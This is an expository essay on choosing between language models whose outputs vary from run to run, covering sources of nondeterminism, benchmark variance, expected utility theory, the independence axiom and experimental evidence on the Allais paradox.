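# Risk attitudes toward variable AI model outputs, and the case against risk neutrality

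## What does it mean to prefer one variable model to another?

A language model given the same task twice can produce two answers of very different quality. Choosing between models therefore means choosing between spreads of possible answers, and a risk attitude is a preference over such spreads. Most rankings order models by the average grade their answers receive. These rankings are risk neutral, because a model that always does fairly well and a model that swings between excellent and useless rank equally whenever their averages match.

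Economists and philosophers have studied choices like this since the eighteenth century, mostly with money as the prize. Their standard account is expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put into its modern form in the 1940s. The theory allows a good deal of caution, so a reasonable person may give up some average quality to get a steadier model. But it also requires a reasonable person's choices to satisfy the independence axiom, which many people's choices violate. Whether it can be reasonable to violate the axiom is therefore a separate question from whether it can be reasonable to be cautious.

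### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how even the distribution is. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, the first token's probability rises to 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.55 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. Other settings remove less probable tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen threshold. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes this intentional randomness, which developers want because it makes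 text more varied and sometimes more correct, from the randomness of the implementation, which persists at temperature 0.

The second kind starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, attributes most of the variation to changes in batch size, rather than to the common explanation that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server handles many people's requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size changes the order of the arithmetic. The company asked an open Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New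 York" and eight in "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 completions were identical, though the deterministic software ran more slowly.

Rounding noise has the most effect when no token is clearly the most likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the noise in token probabilities and found it significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. Ordinary sampling at a higher temperature then draws from probabilities that have already shifted slightly. Users cannot always make sampling less random. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores users' temperature, top-k and nucleus settings, and OpenRouter lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7.

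Small differences between runs can grow larger in agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at the 500 software repairs in the benchmark SWE-Bench-Verified. Repeated attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Tool results and timing can also add variation. Setting the temperature to 0 did not eliminate the variation, and it made one agent perform worse. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, in the same software setup. Another model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at the two temperatures it was tested at. Lowering the temperature to make a model more consistent may therefore reduce its performance.

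On tasks that give partial credit, a model's score can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) gives agents office work across several business applications and awards points for each part done correctly. On a personnel grievance case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 19 of 28 points in one run, 6 in another and none in a third, although the testers reset the applications to the same state each time. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 80%, 70% and 10%, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 10% three times. *SaaS-Bench* attributes the variation to path dependence, in which an early choice, such as which application to open first or how to read an ambiguous form field, can commit the agent to a route that uses up its allowed steps.

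Not every model behaves like this. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort received identical scores in all five runs on 48 of 50 computer-use tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks with several models and found that the share of tasks with a varying score ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Sonnet. The Sonnet figure is uncertain, because a separate round of runs on 87 tasks gave 25.3%. The variation was also concentrated in a minority of tasks. The median task's score hardly changed between repeats, while the tasks that did vary had a standard deviation of 0.35. Benchmark averages hide most of this variation. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of program optimisation, the same agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, but the benchmark-wide score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 points.

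### From answers to lotteries

Decision theorists call a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities a lottery, and a model's possible scores on a task form one. When the model, the task and the settings are fixed, each possible answer has some probability of appearing, and a grader gives each answer a score from 0 to 100. Adding up the probabilities of answers with the same score gives a short list of scores and their probabilities. Server load counts as a source of chance here because a user cannot see or control it.

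The description assumes that the probabilities are known, but three runs of an agent give only a rough idea of them. It also assumes that the score captures everything that matters about an answer, so an honest "I don't know" and a confident falsehood count as the same outcome if both earn 5. Someone who cares about the difference can list them as separate outcomes without changing the theory.

Suppose a steady model, S, always scores 60 on a task, while a variable model, V, scores 95 with probability 0.7 and 5 with probability 0.3. V's mean score is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 5 = 68, so someone who ranks models by average score picks V.

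A user might value each answer at the square root of its score. The step from 5 to 60 matters more to this user than the step from 60 to 95. S is worth √60, or about 7.75, while V is worth 0.7 × √95 + 0.3 × √5, or about 7.49, so the user picks S. V's certainty equivalent is the sure score that the user would find exactly as good as V. Here it is 7.49 squared, or about 56. This user would therefore swap V, with its average of 68, for any model that reliably scored 57.

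The certainty equivalent depends on the utility function, meaning the rule that turns a score into a number for how much it is worth:

| Utility of a score x | Certainty equivalent of V | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| x | 68 | V |
| √x | about 56 | S |
| 1 − e^(−x/100) | about 59 | S |
| x² | about 80 | V |

The last row describes someone who welcomes variation, as a scientist looking for one new idea might. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which set agents to improve machine-learning methods on scientific problems, treats the best run as the most important. In its repeated runs, gains that depended on insight varied more than routine engineering gains. A pass mark can lead someone to welcome variation or avoid it, depending on where it is set. If only answers scoring 90 or more are useful, V succeeds 70% of the time and S never does. If the pass mark is 50, S always succeeds.

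### The axioms and what independence does

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that preferences over lotteries can be represented by an average of utilities if they meet four conditions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) states these conditions for artificial agents, and the same conditions apply to a person choosing between models. A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that A and B are equally good. The lottery pA + (1−p)C leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise.

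- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The person can compare any two lotteries, even if the verdict is a tie.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: for any A, B and C and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing both options with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone.
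- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then some p gives pA + (1−p)C ~ B. A good enough chance of something better can make up for the risk of something worse.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with fruit. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one with the same odds that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. The choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and then they get the fruit they prefer. The same reasoning applies to a service that sends a tenth of its requests to a model the customer chooses and the rest to a model C. A customer who prefers S to V outright should still choose S for that tenth.

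The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u with two properties. First, A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). Second, the utility of a lottery L is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability: u(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ. Since no change of zero and unit turns √x into x, the averager and the square-root user have different preferences, and both satisfy the conditions.

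The models S and V show where the formula comes from. By continuity, every score is as good as some gamble between a perfect answer, worth 100, and a worthless one, worth 0. For the square-root user, a sure 95 is as good as a 0.9747 chance of the perfect answer, a sure 60 as good as a 0.7746 chance, and a sure 5 as good as a 0.2236 chance. Those chances can serve as the utilities. By independence, replacing the 95 in V with its matching gamble makes V neither better nor worse, because the rest of the lottery is unchanged. The same is true of the 5. After both replacements, V is a 0.7 × 0.9747 + 0.3 × 0.2236, or about 0.749, chance of a perfect answer, while S is equivalent to a chance of about 0.775. Independence also implies that a bigger chance of the better prize is better, so the user prefers S.

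The calculation used V's 0.7 probability without adjusting it, which is what it means for value to be linear in probabilities. Raising V's chance of a 95 from 70% to 71% adds about 0.0075 to its value, and so does raising it from 99% to 100%. V overtakes S once its chance of a 95 passes about 73%, against 61% for the averager, but neither of them gives extra value to certainty itself. If a person gives extra weight to the last percentage point because it turns good odds into a guarantee, no utility function over scores can reproduce their preferences. The most famous examples are the choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

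So independence restricts how probabilities enter the evaluation but leaves open how much each score is worth. Ranking models by mean score is the special case in which utility increases linearly with score, and someone can obey all four axioms without ranking models this way.

All of this concerns the person choosing a model. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested a separate question, whether language models' own decisions satisfy the axioms, and found that they did so more often when the models reasoned before answering.

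### Two reasons for choosing the steady model

Decision theorists usually define risk aversion by behaviour. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2019) defines a person as risk averse in any good that comes in amounts if they prefer a sure amount of it to any real gamble with the same average. The square-root user is risk averse in score by this test because they prefer a sure 68 to V, but the test does not show why they have that preference.

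Two people might both pick S for different reasons. The first wants a summary of a long report. An answer scoring 60 conveys the gist, one scoring 95 adds polish, and one scoring 5 is no help, so going from 60 to 95 is worth less to this person than going from 5 to 60. The second has 100 invoices to process, and the score is the number processed correctly. Each mistake takes the same ten minutes to fix, so every point is worth the same. This person still prefers 60 for certain to an average of 68 because they dislike the chance of getting only 5. While the first person is cautious because of diminishing value, the second shows what Johanna Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls pure risk aversion, a willingness to give up expected value itself in return for less spread.

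Both patterns appear in the literature that Stefánsson and Bradley review. The philosopher John Watkins insisted that someone could value each unit of money equally and still turn down favourable bets because of their temperament. Bengt Hansson described the reverse case, in which a professional gambler owns one copy of a book he loves and refuses to stake it on an even chance of three copies or none. An analyst concludes that the gambler is averse to risk. The gambler replies that he is as neutral about risk as his trade requires, and that a second and third copy are worth almost nothing to him.

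Whether expected utility theory can accommodate the invoice case depends on what utility is. On what Thoma calls the substantive reading, utility measures value, meaning how far an outcome advances a person's goals. Maximising expected utility then means maximising expected value, which rules out pure risk aversion. Thoma's example is someone who takes £100 for sure over a 50% chance of £300, which averages £150. On the substantive reading, the theory permits this choice only if the first £100 is worth more to that person than the next £200. Thoma finds the same reading behind standard practice in AI, where designers write down an objective and build a system to maximise its expectation. Ranking models by mean score on a leaderboard depends on similar assumptions. One is that score measures value, which diminishing value challenges, and the other is that value is the thing to average, which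 pure risk aversion challenges.

On the other reading, common among economists, utility is only a device for representing preferences that satisfy the axioms. This reading can accommodate the invoice case. If this person has the utility function 1 − e^(−x/100), the third row of the table, V's certainty equivalent is about 59, just below S's 60. Those preferences satisfy all four axioms, including independence, even though every invoice is worth the same. The axioms constrain preferences between lotteries, not value, so the substantive reading rules out pure risk aversion only because it equates utility with value.

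Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, turn this observation into a theorem about money. They write utility as u(m) = g(f(m)), where f gives the value of an amount m of money and g represents the attitude to pure risk. To separate the two, they use a second good. Trading money against it, with no chance involved, reveals f. They also require that the amount of the second good a person holds never affects that person's preferences between money gambles. It follows that g must be linear or exponential, because only those shapes rank gambles the same way after a constant is added to every outcome's value. With scores in place of money, the person with the report has a curved f and a linear g, while the person with the invoices has a linear f and an exponential g.

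The result undercuts a common belief that expected utility theory ties risk aversion to diminishing value. The economist Menahem Yaari called the two "horses of different colors" and thought that separating them required a different theory. The result's practical use depends on finding a real good that behaves like the rod. The requirement is strict, since the pure attitude must have the same strength at every level of value. Someone who becomes bolder as things go better does not meet it.

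Treating utility as mere representation has problems too. Stefánsson and Bradley object that people want to explain choices as well as describe them, and that a theory meant to guide practical reasoning has to distinguish dislike of risk from diminishing value. Their remaining objection, that advice requires utilities that exist before the choice is made, is the most relevant to anyone recommending a model to others. A hospital deciding whether to buy S or V cannot infer its utility function from a purchase it hasn't made. It has to ask how much worse a 5 is than a 60 for its patients and, separately, how much expected benefit it would give up to avoid the gamble.

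Exponential pure risk aversion is consistent with the axioms of expected utility theory. Other kinds of pure risk aversion violate them, including those in rank-dependent theories, where an outcome's weight depends on whether it is among the best or worst available. Someone might choose S over V because of any of these attitudes or because of diminishing value alone, so showing that they violate the independence axiom requires at least one more choice.

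## When does a preference for a steady model break the independence axiom?

A violation of independence requires at least two choices that no single utility function can produce together. Allais found such a pair in choices between sums of money, and the same pattern can arise in choices between AI models.

### The same eleven requests in two jobs

Suppose a firm has to send a single request to one of two models and cannot tell beforehand what kind of request it will be. Only this request matters, so good answers to other requests cannot make up for a bad answer to this one. The models give the same answer on 89 of every 100 requests. On the other 11, the steady model's answers are acceptable, scoring 70. The erratic model is brilliant on ten of them, scoring 100, and useless on one, scoring 0. The firm faces this choice in two jobs. The 89 shared answers are acceptable in the routine job,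 scoring 70, and useless in the hard job, scoring 0.

| Job | Steady model | Erratic model | Mean score ÷ 100, steady and erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70 for certain | 100 with probability 0.10, 70 with 0.89, 0 with 0.01 | 0.700 and 0.723 |
| Hard | 70 with probability 0.11, 0 with 0.89 | 100 with probability 0.10, 0 with 0.90 | 0.077 and 0.100 |

If utility is the score divided by 100, the last column gives the expected utilities, and the erratic model's is higher by 0.023 in both jobs. The margins match because the shared answers add the same amount to each model's expected utility, 0.623 in the routine job and 0 in the hard one.

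A firm might still want the steady model for the routine job and the erratic model for the hard one. In the routine job, the steady model guarantees an acceptable answer, and the firm may be unwilling to give that up for a gamble with even a 1% chance of getting nothing. The hard job will probably fail with either model, so the firm may prefer a 10% chance of a brilliant answer to an 11% chance of an acceptable one. Mongin's *The Allais paradox* describes Allais's own version, which has two choices. The first is between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. Allais held that very prudent people take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the chance of 500 million in the second.

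No utility function allows this reversal. Choosing the steady model for the routine job requires

u(70) > 0.10 u(100) + 0.89 u(70) + 0.01 u(0).

Taking 0.89 u(70) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(70) > 0.10 u(100) + 0.01 u(0). Choosing the erratic model for the hard job requires

0.10 u(100) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(70) + 0.89 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves 0.10 u(100) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(70), which contradicts the earlier result. The contradiction arises whatever the shape of u, so neither diminishing value nor the exponential kind of pure risk aversion can remove it.

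Strong caution is still compatible with the axiom. If a useless answer has utility 0 and a brilliant one has utility 1, both choices depend on whether u(70) is above 10/11, or about 0.909. A user whose utility is the square root of the score, as a fraction of 100, gives a 70 a utility of 0.837 and chooses the erratic model in both jobs. A user whose utility is the fourth root gives it 0.915 and chooses the steady model in both. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, write that the independence axiom rules out risk-sensitive objectives, and cite Allais. Their claim is too broad if it covers the fourth-root user, who gives up average score for steadiness in both jobs without violating the axiom.

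In either job, switching from the steady model to the erratic one moves ten percentage points of probability from acceptable to brilliant and one point from acceptable to useless. An expected utility maximiser switches whenever the drop in utility from acceptable to useless is less than ten times the rise from acceptable to brilliant. This condition is the same for both jobs, so a firm that prefers the steady model for the routine job and the erratic one for the hard job is not maximising expected utility.

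### Where independence enters

On the 11 requests alone, the steady model gives 70 for certain, and the erratic model gives a gamble with a 10/11 chance of 100 and a 1/11 chance of 0. Each job mixes each option with the same third outcome, in the proportion 11 to 89. That outcome is 70 in the routine job and 0 in the hard job. By independence, a firm that prefers the certain 70 to the gamble should choose the steady model in both jobs, and a firm that prefers the gamble should choose the erratic model in both.

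Mongin points out that the step from Allais's choices to the independence axiom also assumes that a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries is equivalent to a single lottery with the same final probabilities. Someone who rejected that equivalence could reverse their choices without breaking independence. The assumption looks mild for a firm that sees only the finished answer, but it matters more when people learn something between the stages and can act on it.

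Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, explains the reversal with a coin flip like the one for the apple and the banana. Heads is one of the 11 requests on which the models differ, and tails is one of the 89 shared ones. The better off people would have been on tails, the more cautious they become about heads. In the routine job, a firm that gets heads has missed an acceptable answer and may not want to risk a further loss. In the hard job, it has avoided a useless answer and can take more risk. The firm can have the probabilities right in both jobs, because only its willingness to bear the risk changes.

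### When users adapt to the error rate

Someone who maximises expected utility can also appear to violate the axiom if they do something in response to the risk and an observer records only which option they picked.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to a user and an unnoticed error is worth −4. Checking an answer subtracts 0.3, but it raises the value of an error from −4 to 0, because the user catches it and discards the answer. The user has to decide whether to check before knowing if the answer is right. If the error rate is q, trusting the answer has an expected value of (1 − q) − 4q, or 1 − 5q. Checking it has an expected value of (1 − q) − 0.3, or 0.7 − q. The user chooses the option with the higher expected value, and so checks when q exceeds 0.075.

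A model with a 15% error rate is therefore worth 0.55 with checking. A mediocre answer that is certain to be worth 0.55 ties with it. We can then replace each option with a 50% chance of that option and a 50% chance of a perfect answer, without telling the user which source produced the answer they receive.

| Option | Value if trusted | Value if checked | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure mediocre answer | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
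| Model with 15% errors | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Half mediocre, half perfect | 0.775 | 0.475 | 0.775 |
| Half model, half perfect | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Independence requires the mixtures to tie as well, but the user prefers the one with the mediocre answer by 0.15. A slightly better model gives a strict reversal. With a 14% error rate, the model is worth 0.56, so the user chooses it over the mediocre answer. Mixed half and half with a perfect answer, it has a 7% error rate, and the user now trusts it. But that mixture is worth only 0.65, while the mixture with the mediocre answer is worth 0.775.

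The difference comes from how the user treats the perfect answers. A user with the mediocre mixture accepts them at once and gets the full 1. If the user checks everything in the other mixture, a perfect answer brings only 0.7, because the check was wasted. The average of 0.55 and 0.7 is 0.625. Trusting everything at the 7.5% error rate also averages 0.625, with unnoticed errors in place of wasted checks. Once the user's response counts as part of the outcome, the perfect answer is no longer the same third lottery in both mixtures.

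Etchart (2002) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms deal with static choices, in which people make all their decisions before any uncertainty resolves. An analyst can fit the checking user into that framework by treating "use this model and check" and "use this model and trust it" as separate options, each with its own lottery over final values. The user's preferences between those lotteries satisfy independence, even though their preferences between models alone, with the checking left out, do not.

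### Induced preferences over delayed risks

Economists call this kind of preference an induced preference, meaning that it is derived from a more basic preference by including the person's best response to each option in that option's value. It arises here only because the user must decide whether to check an answer before learning which source it came from. If a label identified the source at once, the user would check only the model's answers, and the value of the mixture with the model would rise from 0.625 to 0.775, restoring the tie. The label is therefore worth up to 0.15 to the user.

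Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for people who care when a lottery's uncertainty resolves. To show why someone might care, Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, describe an employee who may get a large promotion several years from now. Hearing the result early lets the employee save less or borrow more today. An employee with no savings and no access to credit cannot do this, but might still want to know early. Kreps and Porteus's theory also allows for this preference. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) call it a pure psychic preference and distinguish it from the planning value of early news about income.

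Ergin and Sarver argue that a preference for early resolution may look purely psychological only because an economist cannot see what the person does with the news. The employee might buy furniture that suits a larger income, or might just prepare mentally. Their main theorem is that, given some further axioms, any preference for early resolution can be represented as if the person took a hidden action between one stage of uncertainty and the next. The user who checks fits this description, and the check is the hidden action.

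However, the example does not fit the original Kreps–Porteus theory. In Ergin and Sarver's classification, the hidden action in that theory can make the stakes larger or smaller but cannot change how the person ranks the lotteries. Checking does change the ranking. A user who trusts everything prefers the mediocre answer to the model with 15% errors, by 0.55 to 0.25, while a user who checks everything prefers the model by the same figures. Machina's *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences* (1984) treats a more general case without that restriction, which Ergin and Sarver's classification also includes. There, independence can fail even among risks that all resolve on the same later date, as the checking user's risks do.

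Pope and Selten (2010), in *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory*, object to the Kreps–Porteus theory on related grounds. For any fixed date of resolution, the theory values a lottery at the average of its outcomes' utilities, which may depend on the date. They add a requirement they consider obvious, that the date should matter less and less as one outcome becomes virtually certain, because someone who is sure of an outcome has nothing left to find out. This requirement forces each outcome's utility to be the same for every date, so the average cannot depend on the date either. The theory can therefore meet the requirement only by making timing irrelevant, which defeats its purpose. Induced preferences avoid the problem because they do not have to value a lottery at the average of its outcomes' utilities.

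Hidden actions cannot explain every departure from independence, though. The user could respond to each part of a mixture with whatever response is best for the whole, and might do better by tailoring the response to each part. A mixture is therefore never worth more than the average of its parts. If someone who knew all the probabilities strictly preferred a random mix of two models to using either one, a hidden action could not be the whole reason.

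In practice, outsiders often see only the choice of model, so they can misjudge the chooser's attitude to risk. Kelsey and Milne (1999), in *Induced Preferences, Nonadditive Beliefs, and Multiple Priors*, describe a similar mistake about beliefs. They consider a person who obeys the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, which extend expected utility to cases without given probabilities. If this person can secretly influence how likely the outcomes are, an observer could wrongly conclude that the person's probabilities do not add up properly. A company that studies which models its customers buy, but not how they check or edit the answers, could similarly misjudge their attitudes to risk.

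### Plans, lost trust and regret

The firm with the routine and hard jobs might also be responding to something the scores leave out, but this would explain its reversal only if it differed between the jobs. Suppose every useless answer has an extra downside, such as having to apologize to a customer. This lowers the utility of a 0 in both jobs and changes both comparisons by the same amount, so the reversal is still impossible. A downside that arose only in the routine job could explain the reversal if it were large enough. The erratic model is ahead by 0.023 and produces one useless answer in 100, so the downside would have to lower the utility of a useless answer by more than 2.3, which is over twice the value of a brilliant answer.

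Having to plan before seeing the answer can have this effect. Suppose the firm can promise a client a usable result before it has seen the answer. Keeping the promise adds 0.1 to the firm's utility and breaking it subtracts 3. In the routine job the firm makes the promise with either model. The steady model is then worth 0.80 and the erratic one 0.723 + 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 3 = 0.792, so the firm prefers the steady model. In the hard job any promise would probably fail, so the firm makes none and prefers the erratic model by 0.100 to 0.077. The firm has reversed its choice in Allais's pattern while maximising expected utility throughout. The promise belongs in the description of the outcome, because an acceptable answer that keeps a promise is a different result from one that nobody was counting on. An observer could test this explanation by letting the firm see the answer before it has to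 promise anything. If the reversal persists, this kind of planning did not cause it.

It is harder to decide whether lost trust should count as a consequence of a failure. A useless answer from a model that almost always works may lead people to stop relying on it, whereas nobody relies on the erratic model in the hard job. At the checking user's prices, eight wasted checks would cost 2.4, enough to reverse the routine choice. But a firm that already knows the failure rate is 1% learns nothing new from one failure. If it starts to check everything anyway, either it did not know the rate, and the lottery was described wrongly, or it is overreacting. Clients who do not know the rate may also react, and the firm should count any lost business as an ordinary consequence.

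Regret could explain the firm's reversal only if it depended on more than how the two models' answers to each request compare. Machina describes regret theory, in which the satisfaction of getting one outcome depends on what the rejected option would have given. Proponents of the theory have shown that it can produce Allais's reversal when the two gambles are statistically independent. These models are not independent, because they give the same answers on the same 89 requests, where there is nothing to regret. Regret over the remaining 11 is the same in both jobs, so it cannot change one choice without changing the other. To explain the reversal, regret would have to depend on something else, such as whether the firm is certain that a failure was avoidable. In the routine job, the firm knows that the steady model would have avoided any useless answer, whereas in the hard job 90 of every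 100 answers from the erratic model are useless and only one of those 90 was avoidable.

Disappointment is different because it depends on how an answer compares with the others that the same model might have given. Machina quotes the decision theorist David Bell, who observed that $10,000 may please people much more as the top prize in a lottery than as the lowest. A useless answer is a shock in the routine job but normal in the hard one, so disappointment could make a useless answer worse mainly in the routine job.

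Pope and Selten call a satisfaction primary if it comes from an outcome regardless of that outcome's probability, and secondary if it depends on what the person knew beforehand, as hope and the advantages of planning do. The apology is primary and fits into an ordinary utility function. Disappointment is secondary, and including it in the outcome means that useless answers from a reliable model and an unreliable one count as different outcomes. Mixing a lottery with something else then changes the outcomes inside it, so independence constrains the choice much less. It is disputed whether redescribing outcomes this way rescues expected utility. Planning is less of a problem, because promises and checks are actions that an observer could record and include in each option.

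## How strong is the Allais evidence against independence?

Allais offered his choices as a thought experiment, and economists and psychologists have since put versions of them to thousands of people, nearly always with money as the prize. Many people reverse their preferences as he expected. The share who do depends on the size of the prizes, the probabilities and how the experimenter presents the options. Some of the reversals may be mistakes rather than real preferences.

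### The choices and their variants

The firm that wanted the steady model for the routine job and the erratic one for the hard job showed the common consequence effect, in which a preference reverses when an outcome shared by both options changes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested this effect in *Prospect Theory* (1979) with prizes far smaller than Allais's 100 million francs. In one problem, 82% of respondents preferred a guaranteed 2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In another, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. The second problem differs from the first only in replacing the 66% chance of 2,400 that both options shared with a 66% chance of nothing.

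Allais's article also contained the example behind the common ratio effect. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) describes how a person can prefer 100 million francs for certain to a 98% chance of 500 million, but also prefer a 0.98% chance of 500 million to a 1% chance of 100 million. The second choice divides every chance of winning by 100. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, which divides the chances by four, 80% of respondents took a certain 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% took a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. Independence forbids this reversal because the options in the second choice are the original options, each mixed with a three-quarters chance of nothing.

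### What makes the effects appear or vanish

In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) re-analysed data from 81 experiments on the common consequence effect, published in 29 studies, and called the effect fragile. According to Blavatskyy and colleagues' common ratio survey, the effect appeared in 38 of these experiments, 27 showed no systematic violation of independence, and in 16 the reverse pattern was more common than Allais's. In the reverse pattern, people choose the riskier option when the alternative is certain, but the safer option when neither is certain.

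Five experiments in Blavatskyy and colleagues' data show how much the design matters. John Conlisk ran two in 1989, one with plain probabilities and one presenting the same lotteries in three steps. Another used small real prizes with a representative Dutch sample. The other two, by Chris Starmer in 1992 and Blavatskyy in 2013, changed the probabilities.

| Experiment | Top prize in 2010 dollars | Probability moved to the top prize and to nothing | Allais's pattern | Reverse pattern |
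|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, plain probabilities | 8.8 million, hypothetical | 0.10 and 0.01 | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, three steps | 8.8 million, hypothetical | 0.10 and 0.01 | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Dutch sample | 28, real | 0.10 and 0.01 | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Starmer | 17, real | 0.10 and 0.10 | 8.9% | 27.4% |
| Blavatskyy | 34, real | 0.25 and 0.25 | 4.3% | 44.3% |

The participants not counted in the last two columns made choices consistent with expected utility. They were a majority in four of the five experiments and about half in the other, Conlisk's plain version.

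The effect is most likely when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when people see plain probabilities rather than a lottery in stages. Plain presentation alone raises the chance of Allais's pattern by about 13 percentage points. Allais's riskier option, like the erratic model, moves ten percentage points of probability to the top prize and one to winning nothing. When experimenters divide the points equally between those two outcomes, the reverse pattern tends to be more common, as in the results at the bottom of the table.

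One explanation is that people ignore small differences between probabilities. An 11% chance and a 10% chance look alike, so people compare the prizes and take the larger one. In Blavatskyy's 2013 design, the corresponding chances were 50% and 25%, which are easy to tell apart. If this explanation is right, part of the classic effect comes from a shortcut in comparing the two low-probability gambles and has little to do with a preference for certainty.

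The common ratio effect has held up better. Blavatskyy and colleagues collected 143 experimental designs from 39 articles, with 14,909 observations, and found a statistically reliable effect in 59% of the designs, no effect in 30% and the reverse in 10.5%. Larger reductions in the probabilities make the pattern more likely. Reducing them to a hundredth of their original values, as in Allais's example, instead of a quarter raises the probability of the pattern by about 13 percentage points. Describing the lotteries plainly raises it by about 21. Blavatskyy and colleagues accept that the results could count as strong evidence against expected utility but reserve judgement, because experimenters may have favoured designs that produce the effect.

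Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, report that a higher share of the same 143 designs, 78%, fit the common ratio effect. They use a looser criterion, which counts a design whenever the safer option is more popular in the original problem than in the scaled-down one, however small the difference. Whether such a difference is evidence against expected utility at all depends on what one assumes about mistakes.

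### How random error can imitate a violation

People who face the same choice twice, even within a short time, often choose differently. Suppose someone maximizes expected utility and assigns a utility of 1 to winning 4,000, 0.85 to winning 3,000 and 0 to winning nothing. A certain 3,000 has an expected utility of 0.85 and an 80% chance of 4,000 has 0.80, a difference of 0.05. If both chances are divided by four, the expected utilities are 0.2125 and 0.20, and the difference shrinks to 0.0125.

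Now suppose the person misjudges each lead by a random, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.06 in both problems. Such errors reverse a lead of 0.05 about 20% of the time and a lead of 0.0125 about 42% of the time. The person therefore chooses the certain 3,000 80% of the time, but the 25% chance of 3,000 only 58% of the time. If the errors in the two problems are independent, Allais's pattern appears in 33% of pairs and the reverse pattern in 12%. Someone whose underlying preferences satisfy independence exactly would therefore show Allais's pattern nearly three times as often as the reverse.

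The direction of this bias depends on the prizes. Someone who slightly preferred the gamble would produce more reverse patterns, for the same reason. But experimenters have mostly chosen prizes for which the majority prefers the sure option, so error tends to produce more Allais patterns than reverse ones.

Error of this kind does not produce the common consequence effect. As in the example of the firm's two jobs, replacing a shared outcome leaves the difference in expected utility unchanged, so equal errors should reverse the preference equally often in both problems. A sceptic would also have to assume that people make more mistakes in one of the problems, perhaps because a gamble with three outcomes is harder to assess. The objection about noise is therefore weaker against the classic Allais choices than against the common ratio effect, although results for the Allais choices vary more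 from one design to another.

Researchers also disagree about how to add randomness to expected utility. The example adds an error to the comparison between the two options, but the randomness could instead be in how people value the prizes, so that how much 3,000 is worth to someone changes from day to day. On any given day, that person has a definite utility function, and dividing every probability of winning by four cannot change which option they prefer. The safer option should then be equally popular in both problems, and any reliable difference counts against expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer this model, partly because adding an error to the value of whole lotteries can make people choose an option that is worse in every respect. Their preference is reasonable on theoretical grounds, but it does not show which kind of error real people make.

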